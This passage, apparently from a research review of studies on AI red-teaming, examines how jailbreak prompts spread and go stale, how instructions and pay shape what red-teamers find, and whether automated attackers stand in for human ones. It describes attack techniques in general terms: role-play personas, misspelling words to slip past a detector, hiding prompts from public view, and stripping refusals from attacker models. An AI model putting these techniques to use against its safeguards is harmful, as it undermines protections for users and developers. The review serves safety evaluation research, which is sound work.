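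Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts into 131 families by similarity of wording. About nine in ten families were small, and on average these appeared on two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 largest averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. They suggest that effective prompts spread further and inspire variants, which would fit payoff-biased copying. But they measured lifetime from a family's first post to its last, which accounts for part of the difference in lifetime. A family with 40 posts will usually cover a longer period than one with two, even if people post at random. A prompt can also stay online long after it stops working.

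Prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. Some users slowed this spread to avoid detection. Shen and colleagues found users of one prompt family asking one another not to post it publicly, and that family took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites.

They had a point, because OpenAI seems to have blocked the popular prompts first. Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts from the 11 largest families on three versions of GPT-3.5. The share of replies that answered a forbidden question was 68.5% for the March 2023 version, 67.1% for June's and 10.3% for November's. Without any jailbreak, the November model answered 41.6% of the questions, many of which concerned fairly mild topics such as legal advice, so using a popular jailbreak worked less well than asking directly. With some of the prompts, the model even refused to add one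 and one. It had apparently learned to recognise the prompts themselves, and this protection was as narrow as the repairs in Tensor Trust. Misspelling a tenth of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to 86%.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used data from the same year to measure how quickly a defence goes out of date. They trained a jailbreak detector on one month of prompts, and the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The change was gradual enough that the detector could keep up by retraining every week on its own guesses, with no new human labels.

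Much of that gradual change probably reflects an assumption about copying. Piet and colleagues took their harmless prompts from the logs of a public chatbot, but AI companies' own traffic is private, so they simulated how often people used most of the jailbreaks. For about three-quarters of them, they used archived vote counts from the website JailbreakChat. They assumed that half of users are novices, who choose prompts in proportion to their total votes, and half are experienced users, who choose in proportion to how fast the votes are growing. Suppose that prompt A has 300 votes and gains one a day, while prompt B has 100 and gains nine. Novices would choose A 75% of the time and experienced users would choose B 90% of the time, so B would get 57.5% of attempts overall. This is a reasonable model of people following a trend, but nobody has checked it against real use. Shen and colleagues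 also report that the site stopped updating after May 2023, so later votes may be of little use for studying new attacks.

More recent evidence covers the lifetime of jailbreaks less well. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 attacks from online communities between January and May 2025 and tested them on nine commercial models. Attacks often failed to carry over from one model to another, which would limit how far a copied prompt can spread. But the analysis is a snapshot, so it doesn't show how long each attack kept working.

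*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) describes a way to measure how long injections stay on web pages. The researchers found pages that contained an injection in October 2025, then looked for it in archived copies from three, six and twelve months earlier. This method favours long-lived injections, since one that appeared in June and vanished in August would never enter the sample. The injections succeeded in only 81 of 5,200 trials across all the models tested. People who plant text on a web page may never learn whether any AI obeyed it, so they can't choose what to copy based on what worked, and useless injections could spread as easily as effective ones.

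Copying is also normal among criminals. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, 2026) studied cybercrime forums using a collection of more than 100 million posts. They report that most cybercrime relies on ready-made scripts and services, and that people with little skill find these more useful than writing code with AI. They also think others have overstated the role of jailbroken models as hacking teachers, because newcomers value the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge. A beginner who can copy a working script from a forum may not need to jailbreak a model.

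### Attempts that depend on one another

When attackers copy one another, one person's success changes the others' chances. Suppose ten people each have a 10% chance of finding a jailbreak in a given week. If they work alone, one of them will succeed on average, and the chance that all ten succeed is one in ten billion. If whoever finds a jailbreak posts it at once, and it works for everybody, then all ten succeed in 65% of weeks and nobody does in the rest. The chance that somebody breaks the model is 65% in both cases, but sharing raises the expected number of people who do from one to 6.5.

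Copying also shifts the mix of strategies towards whatever has worked recently, and repairs shift it again. In Tensor Trust, a repair protected only one account, so attackers could still use a copied text against thousands of others. An AI company can repair a model for all its users at once, so everyone who relied on the same prompt must look for another at the same time. After the November 2023 update, attackers could have found one among the less popular families, where Shen and colleagues identified three prompts that still worked more than 80% of the time.

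## How do instructions and incentives change what red-teamers find?

Red-teamers usually start from instructions that somebody else wrote, and often work for pay, whereas a hobbyist who jailbreaks a chatbot at home decides what to look for and when to stop. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 exercises with human attackers and 190 automated methods, and found that the instructions differ along thirteen dimensions.

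| Dimension | One extreme | Another extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Risk area | Any harmful behaviour | One field, such as medicine |
| Length | A single line | Several hundred words |
| Examples | None | Complete attacks to imitate |
| Definitions of harm | None | Many categories, with criteria for each |
| Expertise | No requirement | Licensed professionals |
| Target and access | A chat window on a text model | A programming interface to an AI agent |
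| Rules of conduct | A list of forbidden actions | An order to ignore ethical limits |
| Role | Writing prompts only | Separate roles for prompting, judging and reporting |
| Evaluation | A yes-or-no verdict afterwards | A numerical score after each attempt |
| Form of the report | Free text | A fixed template |
| Time | Thirty minutes | Two weeks |
| Coordination | Everyone at one event | Each attacker working separately |
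| Incentives | Fixed pay or prizes | An appeal to help make AI safe |

Some of these choices rule out whole strategies. Meta, for example, told crowdworkers to keep each message under about 30 words, so they couldn't use the long persona prompts that Yu and colleagues collected. One competition gave no points to attacks that took more than a set number of turns, which discouraged gradual escalation. A low success rate in such an exercise doesn't show that a model resists the strategies the rules excluded.

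Organisers tend to limit what human red-teamers may do, for example by forbidding them to delete data. But they often tell attacking language models that no ethical limits apply, probably because the models might otherwise refuse to attack.

### One attacker, 45 sets of instructions

To measure the effect of wording, Feffer and colleagues took five instruction texts from exercises with human attackers, run by Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, the Korean university KAIST and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A language model rewrote each text for three risk domains (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that domain, the middle one named loss of life, and the most detailed added a request for help with making a poison.

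The attacker, the language model GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 harmful requests for each set. A standard program then had it revise the requests based on the target's replies. Across five open-weight targets, this produced 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted 6 or more as a success. The attacker, the revision method and the judge stayed the same throughout.

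| Property of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Least, medium or most detail about the risk | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without definitions of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

Success rates were higher with the least and the most detailed instructions than with the middle level, but by about two percentage points at most. The rise from the middle level to the most detailed came entirely from psychological harm, where the success rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. In the other two domains, it fell as the instructions became more detailed, from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm.

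Adding detail also changed the subject. The middle level for autonomy was about copyright, and the most detailed version asked for a long passage from a novel, which most people wouldn't consider a threat to their autonomy. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of changing the subject.

Broad instructions also leave the attacker free to choose easier goals. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only physical harm, but about 5% of the time at both of the more detailed levels. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe harm sets off refusals. If so, attacks under the broad instructions may have succeeded more often partly because they avoided the harms that the model refuses most reliably. Library staff told only to make the chatbot misbehave might get it to insult a novelist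 and never try to make it reveal an ending.

The results for examples and definitions depend on very few texts. Only Anthropic's and AISI's included examples, and only Meta's and AISI's defined the harms. AISI's text is in both averages, so if all five texts contributed about equally, the difference between Anthropic's and Meta's success rates was roughly

$$2 \times (21.7 - 15.1) \approx 13 \text{ percentage points}.$$

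But these two texts also differ in other ways. Meta's text told attackers to avoid clearly offensive words and keep messages short, and either rule could have reduced their success. Feffer and colleagues suggest that examples give the attacker a pattern to imitate, while definitions provoke refusals. They acknowledge that other differences between the texts may explain part of both effects.

Instruction length had the strongest statistical effect, but the researchers measured length rather than assigning it. Long instructions did slightly better than short ones in the raw figures but worse after adjustment for the other properties. Medium-length instructions did worst either way. The tests make all these results look more certain than they are, because they don't account for the quirks of individual sets of instructions. Twenty thousand attacks are enough to learn a lot about these 45 sets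 of instructions, but 45 is a small sample of the ways to write them.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions matter nearly as much as the choice of target. In their statistical model, a typical change of risk domain multiplied the odds of success by 1.24 and a typical change of target by 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. However, the two matter about equally only when the targets are about equally easy to attack. When the researchers added a much more robust commercial model, the factor for targets rose to about 5.7, enough to raise a 17% success rate to 54%.

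The researchers say the commercial model confirmed their findings, but its results support those findings unevenly. In attacks on that model alone, length had no significant effect (p = 0.33), and the effects of detail and examples barely reached significance (p = 0.047 and 0.049). Only the result for definitions was clear (p = 0.006).

All the attackers in this experiment were language models. The wording of the instructions affected what they did, but Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't show whether it affects people in the same way. A person might skim a long text or ask the organiser what it means. Examples could also narrow what people think of trying, as familiarity with published jailbreaks may have done for the experts in Yu and colleagues' study. A success rate would not measure this narrowing.

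### Attackers who know the harm at first hand

Evidence from people is richer but less controlled. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied participatory red-teaming in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. In this method, the people affected by a harm do the attacking, on the theory that they will recognise prejudice that outsiders overlook. The 20 participants were students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. South Koreans call such a university *jibangdae*, a derogatory word, and often assume that its graduates are less able.

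The participants had 45 minutes to get a model to produce stereotypes about people like themselves. They could choose the model they knew best or most wanted to attack, and 16 of the 20 chose ChatGPT, one of whom also chose Gemini. They also received optional cards suggesting six strategies, with examples on unrelated subjects. They made 82 attacks, averaging 6.7 turns, and rated 52 as successful, 14 as ambiguous and 16 as failures.

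Many of the scenarios came from the participants' own lives. One participant had worked as a private tutor and knew that parents in some neighbourhoods wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. He had the model play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then belittles the tutor to a friend on the phone. Someone without his experience could have written this prompt, but would have been less likely to think of it.

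Role-play with a prejudiced character was the most common strategy, and 26 of 37 such attacks succeeded. Asking the model to report objectively on what society thinks succeeded in 7 of 16 attempts. The difference could be chance (p ≈ 0.07 in a standard test). The two kinds of success also mean different things. When a participant tells the model to play an interviewer who belittles a candidate, the prompt supplies the prejudice, so a success shows that the model will write contemptuous remarks on request but doesn't show that an ordinary job applicant would encounter them.

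The cards clearly affected how people worked. Most participants kept them open throughout, and several adapted one successful pattern repeatedly. One participant used role-play in five of eight attacks, changing the character from an interviewer to a blind date. But role-play was also the favourite of the students in Rome, so the cards may not explain its popularity. Testing whether they do would require a group without cards, which the study didn't have.

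The work sharply increased participants' distress (Cohen's d = 1.08, meaning that the average rise exceeded the standard deviation of the individual changes). They also became more conscious of stigma (d = 0.71) and rated their group's standing lower (d = 0.47), although their individual self-esteem didn't measurably change. Five had reactions worrying enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. The researchers had already turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so an exercise without screening might do more harm.

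Yet 14 of the 20 wanted more time, and participants said that protecting others like them gave them a sense of agency. This makes it hard to predict when such attackers would stop if nobody ended the session. The study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it is also unclear how much the participants' experience added to what they found. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), an earlier survey of such exercises, likewise says only that a team's make-up "may" influence which problems it finds.

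Organisers can also use instructions to decide where people attack. *STAR* (2024) describes a method that generates a separate instruction for each attempt by filling in a template, for instance with a rule to break and a demographic group to target. An organiser can then spread attempts evenly over groups, including combinations of race and gender that people might never try on their own. This helps find gaps in a model's protection, but because the organiser sets the spread of goals, that spread is not evidence of what attackers prefer.

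### What larger rewards buy

The best evidence on financial incentives comes from ordinary software. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report security flaws. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, studied Google's programme before and after July 2024, when Google raised the top reward for flaws in its most important systems from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards for the least important systems stayed the same.

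In the six months after Google raised its rewards, it received about 37% more flaws per month than in the previous eighteen. This is weak evidence that the money increased the total, because a test for a jump when rewards rose gave a range from 8 fewer flaws per month to 28 more. The evidence is stronger for valuable flaws. Flaws in the most important systems rose by three a month, and the jump was statistically significant (p = 0.028). Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 a month to 4.7. Two Google programmes with unchanged rewards showed no significant rise.

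The higher rewards attracted a small group of very productive newcomers and led people already in the programme to look for more valuable flaws, but they didn't increase the number of newcomers each month. Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing professionals, who choose work by what it pays, from people who come across a flaw while using a product and report it regardless of the exact reward.

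Jailbreakers may divide in a similar way, since many of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed attacked models for fun. If so, a larger prize would change what the professionals attack and how long they persist, but would have little effect on the hobbyists. Nobody has run this comparison for jailbreaks, however. Google may also have drawn its new talent from rival programmes, so each company might gain less if they all tripled their rewards at once.

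The size of a bonus may matter less than whether people believe that trying harder will improve their results. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Ho and colleagues (2015) in which larger bonuses worked if crowdworkers held this belief. A red-teamer who has failed against a robust model for two hours may reasonably doubt that more effort will help, so doubling the prize might do little.

Paying for each success also gives people a reason to leave early. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), a study of public software bounties, estimates that the expected payoff from the $k$-th discovery in a programme is proportional to $k^{-0.45}$. The tenth discovery is worth about 35% as much as the first, so a researcher may earn more by switching to a new programme. If AI red-teamers behave the same way, they will find a model's easy jailbreaks and move on, and the small number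 of later findings will make the model look safer than it is.

Much less is known about hourly or flat pay. Kim and colleagues paid $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours. Security professionals received $2,000 for ten hours in the Gray Swan exercise whose instructions Feffer and colleagues used. These exercises had different attackers, targets and goals, so comparing their results would not show the effect of pay.

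*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) illustrates how a developer might argue that its protections are adequate. In the example, the developer pays contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for evading the safeguards, and pays members of the public only for requests they get fulfilled. The paper calls this a proper incentive, but it reports no comparison with other payment schemes. The design is sensible, since someone on a flat wage loses nothing by giving up. Still, participants in Yu and colleagues' study persisted through repeated failures for a fixed reward.

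### What the rules count

People also respond to what a scheme pays for. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes a bounty at the hacker conference DEF CON for reports of flaws in a language model. The organisers wanted evidence of systematic failures, but one security engineer began by submitting single prompts that had each produced something harmful. The lower of two reward levels paid $50, which kept people motivated but also let them mass-produce individual jailbreaks for many small payments. The judges changed their criteria twice on the first day.

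Pay can lead participants to submit one-off jailbreaks instead of reports on systematic flaws. Suppose a single jailbreak takes 15 minutes and earns $50, while a report takes eight hours and earns $500 (both times and the $500 are invented). The jailbreaks then pay $200 an hour and the report $62.50. An analyst who found mostly one-off jailbreaks in the submissions might conclude that attackers prefer them, when the participants had chosen them for the higher hourly pay.

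Anthropic used rewards to encourage people to continue after a model first complies, as a criminal who needs a usable answer would have to. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a test of the company's filters in which participants looked for a universal jailbreak, one method that works on most forbidden requests in a domain. The top reward was $35,000, and each additional strong answer multiplied the payment by 1.05. An answer counted as strong if it had at least 75% of the detail that an unprotected model would give.

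Anthropic showed participants the test questions and scoring criteria, and reports that this improved their submissions. But the company also changed the rewards, the definition of success and how participants got access in the same revision, so it would be hard to tell which change helped. Participants who know the scoring criteria also have information that an outside attacker would lack.

Prizes can even affect the length of an attack. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, the shortest successful prompt for a challenge won $200, so participants who had already succeeded had a reason to keep trimming. The winning prompts may therefore be much shorter than those people would write just to make the attack work. The competition also paid $8,000 of its $14,600 in ranking prizes to first place and $250 to seventh. Such a steep scale might keep the leaders working and lead everyone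 else to give up, but the organisers didn't try a flatter one.

Automated attackers exploit scoring rules too. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers rewarded a model for writing attacks that differed from one another and found that it could raise its score by adding arbitrary text. They penalized longer attacks, partly because they thought real people were more likely to discover short, simple ones.

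Schemes that pay for novelty have a different drawback for anyone studying attackers. Repeat reports of the same trick are a nuisance to a company paying for new vulnerabilities, but they are worth recording if it wants to know how often attackers use each strategy. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), OpenAI found that one round of public submissions revealed few problems its own red teams had missed, but did show which routes of attack were most common.

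## Can AI attackers stand in for human ones?

Human red-teamers are slow and expensive, and the work can distress them, so many researchers now use programs to write the attacks. Whether this is good enough depends on the purpose of the test, because an automated attacker may find as many failures as people do without finding the same failures in the same proportions.

Suppose the library's staff get its chatbot to reveal eight endings out of ten, nearly always through role-play. An AI attacker also gets eight, but nearly always by asking in a cipher. Either test would show that the chatbot reveals endings. If the library then trained the chatbot to refuse ciphers and retested it with the AI attacker, the chatbot would look much safer, but readers who prefer role-play would get as many endings as before.

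The formula for expected success uses $q$, the chance that a strategy works, and $p$, the share of attempts that use each strategy. An automated attacker can help estimate $q$ if it carries out the strategy about as well as a person would. It can supply $p$ only if someone has shown that it chooses strategies as people do. An evaluator needs $p$ to predict how often real users will succeed, but not to list weaknesses to fix.

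### People and programs

In an early comparison, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li and colleagues at Scale AI had people attack models over several messages. These attackers often broke defences that had held up well against automated attacks. But each automated attack was a single message, so the people may have done better because they were human or because they had more turns. Researchers have since automated multi-turn attacks too.

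In the largest comparison, however, users who used some automation succeeded more often than those who worked by hand. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed attacks on Crucible, a site run by their employer, the security company Dreadnode. Crucible sets challenges such as extracting a secret string from a language model. Users can type into a chat window or write a program that sends messages for them. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. Those who automated at least part of their attack on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who did everything by hand.

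These success rates are per user and challenge. Only 2% of individual attempts succeeded. The automated figure combines two groups. Users solved the challenge in 76.9% of the 160 cases where they relied entirely on programs, and in 63.1% of the 187 cases where they also typed some attacks by hand.

In all of these cases, a person still decided what to automate, so the study compares people who wrote programs with people who didn't. It is therefore weak evidence about whether a language model could replace a human attacker.

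The users also chose whether to automate, and those who did may have differed from the rest. They don't seem to have picked easier challenges. If we weight manual users' success rates on each challenge by the challenges that automated users attempted, the average is about 48%, almost the same as before. But somebody who can write an attack program probably knows more about language models than the average visitor, and may be more determined.

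Programs also make many more attempts. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual one. The larger figure can't apply to all 868 automated sessions, because that would make about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice as many as in the whole dataset. If the manual figure is right, automated sessions averaged at most about 72 attempts. At a success rate of 2% per attempt, even 72 independent attempts would produce at least one success 77% of the time, compared with 15% for eight.

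The method of sorting sessions made this difference larger. The researchers first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 messages as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. They then trained a classifier, which relied most heavily on the number of messages, and had language models judge the likely cases of automation. Somebody who looked at a challenge, sent three messages and left would therefore count as a manual failure. Part of the gap between 69.5% and 47.6% probably reflects the difference between people who persisted and people who were just looking around.

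According to Mulla and colleagues, automation helped most with challenges that reward systematic exploration or pattern matching, while manual attacks sometimes did better where creative reasoning mattered. Users who automated their attacks had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. One exception was a challenge to extract protected data from a database through a chatbot, where 41% of manual users succeeded, compared with 25% of automated users. Automation had its largest advantage on a challenge that involved running forbidden commands, where 75% of automated users succeeded, compared with 8% of manual users. But only about four people automated their attacks on each of these challenges, so one more success or failure would have changed the automated success rate by about 25 percentage points.

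The speed figures are harder to use because they conflict. For one challenge, the text gives a typical manual solving time of 167 minutes, but the results table shows that nobody solved it manually.

### A contest with the same scenarios

Nasr and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by testing a search program and the participants in their public competition on 29 scenarios, each with the same task, defence and model for both. In the program, one language model rewrote prompt injections and another scored how close each had come to working. The program kept promising versions for further rewriting and could query the target up to 800 times.

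| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All human participants together | 100% |
| Best of the three people who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, one run | 69% |
| The other two people who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

The 100% success rate for humans counts a scenario as broken if anyone succeeded, and up to several hundred people tried each one. The program had one run per scenario, without restarts. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success, three runs would break 97% of scenarios. The true gain would probably be smaller, because the program might fail every time on the harder scenarios. Nasr and colleagues still expect several runs to help considerably, because results varied a lot from run to run.

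The best of the three individuals beat the program by only about two scenarios, and all three may have put more effort into some scenarios than others. The results are good evidence that a large group of people finds failures that one run of this program misses, but they don't show that a typical red-teamer would beat it. Automated attackers may also have improved since 2025.

Nasr and colleagues give two more general reasons why such comparisons are hard. The first is that human skill varies widely. An open competition attracts experts, beginners and people who keep submitting the same thing, so the average participant may look much weaker than a professional red team. Two evaluators could draw opposite conclusions from the same contest if one compares a program with the average participant and the other compares it with the best.

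A program can also make hundreds of attempts while a person is still thinking about the next one. Comparing the two over the same number of attempts therefore favours people, but giving them the same number of hours may favour programs. An evaluator who cares about cost would also have to compare wages with computing bills, and the result would change with either price.

Comparing human and automated success rates can mislead when one is measured per attempt and the other per scenario. Against GPT-5 mini with a defence that repeats the user's request, 0.2% of people's submissions in one scenario succeeded, while the automated search broke 69% of scenarios within 800 queries. At 0.2% per attempt, 800 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 80% of the time.

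### The capability gap

Whether an automated attacker finds as many failures as people also depends on which language model it uses. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets. They used four automated methods that imitate human approaches, including one that builds up over several messages. For each of 50 harmful requests, they counted an attack as successful if any of up to 25 attempts worked.

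They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its score. More capable targets were harder to break, and success fell quickly once the target's score exceeded the attacker's. The researchers fitted a curve of this form for each target:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{success rate}) = \alpha + \beta\,\big[\operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t)\big], \qquad \operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

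Here $a$ is the attacker's score and $t$ is the target's, both as fractions. The expression in square brackets is the capability gap, $\beta$ measures how much the gap matters, and $\alpha$ allows some targets to be more robust than others with the same score. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 2$ (values invented for illustration), an attacker that scores 60% would succeed 69% of the time against a target that scores 50%, 50% against one that scores 60%, 29% against one that scores 70%, and 12% against one that scores 80%.

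A low success rate may therefore mean only that the evaluator chose a weak attacker. If a company used the same attacker every year, its models would also appear safer as they became more capable, even if real attackers had switched to better tools.

Safety training may partly explain why attacks succeed less often against more capable targets. Newer models tend to be more capable, and their developers may also have put more work into safety. Four early Llama models from Meta resisted attacks much better than expected from their capability scores, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training.

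From these curves, the researchers forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve. They did not test any people, and instead represented a human attacker by an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. Their strongest AI attacker scored about 62%, so the forecast extends the curve well beyond the attackers they observed. It also assumes that a person's skill at jailbreaking depends on academic knowledge in the same way as a model's does. The researchers' own results give some reason to doubt this, because scores in subjects like psychology predicted attack success better than scores in science and engineering. A person's abilities also aren't really fixed if they can copy a method from a forum or get help from a stronger model.

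Many models also refuse to help with red-teaming, so Panfilov and colleagues first retrained their attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove the refusals. An evaluator who skipped this step might end up with an attacker that pursues mild goals but refuses severe ones. The results would reflect the attacker's safety training as well as the target's.

### Equal totals, different failures

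Even if people and programs succeed equally often, they may succeed at different things. The clearest evidence comes from research on lie detection, not jailbreaks. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell true personal stories from invented ones, then asked 330 people to rewrite one story each to change the classifier's label. The language model Llama 3.3 made 330 attacks under the same instructions.

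Some attackers had to make a true story look invented, and others had to make an invented story look true. They could try up to ten times, and saw the classifier's verdict and confidence after each attempt. They also had to preserve the story's meaning and roughly its length.

The researchers kept the 293 human attacks whose writers had passed the attention checks, then dropped the 70 that independent raters had found least faithful to the original stories. They also dropped 52 of the model's attacks for being too short. This left 223 human attacks and 278 model attacks.

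| Goal | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make a true story look invented | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Make an invented story look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Both goals together | About 52% | About 54% |

Llama 3.3 almost never managed to make a true story look invented, but it was far better than people at making an invented story look true. The bottom row alone doesn't show this difference, so the model looks like an excellent substitute for people. If nine in ten real attackers wanted to pass off inventions as truth, a test with Llama 3.3 would predict an 82% success rate, but people would achieve 53%. If only one in ten wanted this, the test would predict 13% and people would achieve 52%.

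The model changed stories in much the same direction whatever the goal. People used fewer words about thinking when they wanted a story to seem true and more when they wanted it to seem invented, while the model used fewer in both cases. Part of this was the way it writes. When Pfründer and colleagues asked it to paraphrase stories without mentioning deception, 35.4% of the invented ones passed as true after a single rewrite. Asking it to deceive the classifier raised that to 53.8% on the first attempt, so it did respond to the goal, but neither instruction succeeded in making true stories look invented.

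A classifier of personal stories is very different from a chatbot that refuses requests. The participants were also ordinary online workers rather than red-teamers, and the researchers analysed only one attacking model and one classifier in detail. We therefore can't use the percentages to infer how people and models differ when they write jailbreaks, but this one example does show that similar totals don't guarantee similar failures.

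For jailbreaks and prompt injections, the evidence is mostly about which strategies attackers use, not how often they use them. Nasr and colleagues looked through the attacks their search program produced and noticed no completely new strategy. This suggests that the program draws on ideas people have already published, but it might still use a strategy ten times as often as people do. Nasr and colleagues don't report how often the program used each strategy, which would allow a comparison with the students in Rome, who used impersonation and fiction in half of their conversations.

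Panfilov and colleagues point out that human and automated attackers each miss attacks that the other finds. Automated methods don't naturally produce some of the strategies that people have discovered, even though those strategies often work on many models. People often miss strange strings of text that a computer can find if it has access to a model's inner workings.

An automated attacker's strategies also depend on its designers. The four methods Panfilov and colleagues tested give the attacking model examples that people selected, and the model may imitate them. Feffer and colleagues found that the wording of instructions also affects what automated attackers do, so an evaluator could get quite different mixes of strategies from the same model.

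### Attackers with a biography

Telling a model whom to imitate can make automated attacks more varied, and perhaps more human. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) built on an existing program that rewrites harmful requests by combining a type of risk with a style of attack. They added a persona, a short description of an imaginary person, and asked GPT-4o to rewrite each request as that person might.

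Some personas were red-teaming experts, described by their profession, background and typical behaviour. Others were ordinary users, described by details such as age, religion, political views and wealth. The researchers wrote two of each by hand. They also had GPT-4o propose a new persona for each request during the attack. A judge model scored how well the new persona and the current one suited the request, and the program kept whichever scored higher, or the new one if they tied.

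They tested the attacks on six models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families, starting from up to 150 harmful requests. The diversity score in the table is higher when the attacks share fewer words.

| Persona | Average success rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Historical revisionist (expert) | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Political strategist (expert) | About 21% | 0.553 |
| Stay-at-home mother (ordinary user) | 14.3% | 0.565 |
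| Yoga instructor (ordinary user) | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Experts invented by GPT-4o | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Ordinary users invented by GPT-4o | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Expert personas made attacks more successful, and the invented ones also made them more varied. This is useful for finding weaknesses. But the most successful persona, the historical revisionist, worked by moving requests to an earlier era. The persona's description had introduced this strategy, so the gain may be better evidence about the strategy than about historical revisionists.

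None of these measurements shows whether the attacks resemble those of real people. Prompts can share few words and still be things that nobody would type. The method also selects the persona that best suits a request, regardless of how many such people attack AI models. One of the most distinctive phrases in the stay-at-home mother's successful attacks was "mom discreetly", which seems closer to caricature than to what a real mother would write. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their personas can be stereotypical and fall far short of real people's experience.

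Their main results do not include a systematic comparison of a persona's attacks with those of a matching person. The closest is a study in which 11 professionals who evaluate or red-team AI systems wrote personas and used the program to generate attacks from them. Ten of the 11 wrote at least one persona about themselves, often mentioning their jobs and hobbies.

The attacks surprised all the participants, who said they wouldn't have thought of taking the requests in those directions. One described some of the attacks as plausible but not necessarily things they would say. Another thought most of them sounded like an outsider describing a group. Deng and colleagues present the surprise as an advantage, and it probably is for a red-teamer who has run out of ideas. But the result is discouraging as a test of whether a persona predicts its author's behaviour.

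The professionals' edits to the generated attacks seem to have mattered more than the personas. Those who made more edits had more successes (r = 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (r = −0.68). These correlations tentatively suggest that the program was helping people attack rather than replacing them, but there were only 11 people, and they had limited time for each activity.

Participants were also more willing to push towards harmful content when they wrote about an invented person. One said that writing "I" felt too close. The same red-teamers might therefore produce milder attackers when asked to describe themselves than when asked for fictional villains.

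### How many users are adversarial?

*HEV Generative Sandbox* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) simulated a wider population, in which most users mean no harm. A program generated about 6,000 questions in six areas, including law, medicine and everyday conversation. Four types of simulated user then asked seven models these questions. Cautious users added reminders to behave safely, standard users left the questions unchanged, careless users added typing errors and other noise, and adversarial users tried to jailbreak the model. On average, the estimated chance of a harmful reply was 12.7% for cautious users, 16.6% for standard ones, 17.8% for careless ones and 55.0% for adversarial ones.

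The researchers' formula for overall risk includes the proportion of each type of user, as it should. But the overall average they report for each model weights all four types equally, which is only right if a quarter of users are trying to jailbreak it, and this choice of weights affects which model looks safer.

| Users | GPT-4 | GLM-4 |
|---|---|---|
| All standard | 14.3% | 17.2% |
| All adversarial | 60.1% | 41.5% |
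| Equal shares of all four types | 25.4% | 22.4% |
| 99% standard, 1% adversarial | 14.8% | 17.4% |

GLM-4, a smaller model from the Chinese company Zhipu, looks safer than GPT-4 if the four types of user are equally common. GPT-4 looks safer if 1% of users are adversarial and the rest are standard, and this holds until about 13% are adversarial. As with the invented models A and B earlier, which model looks safer depends on the share of attackers.

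Liu and colleagues do not report checking the simulated users against real ones. Their adversarial user applies five jailbreaking strategies through a language model, but it has no motive and no reason to give up. The 55.0% is a fair measure of how the seven models respond to these strategies when a language model applies them. Treating it as the success rate of malicious users assumes that they choose strategies in the same way as the simulated user and carry them out equally well.

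### Attackers who want money

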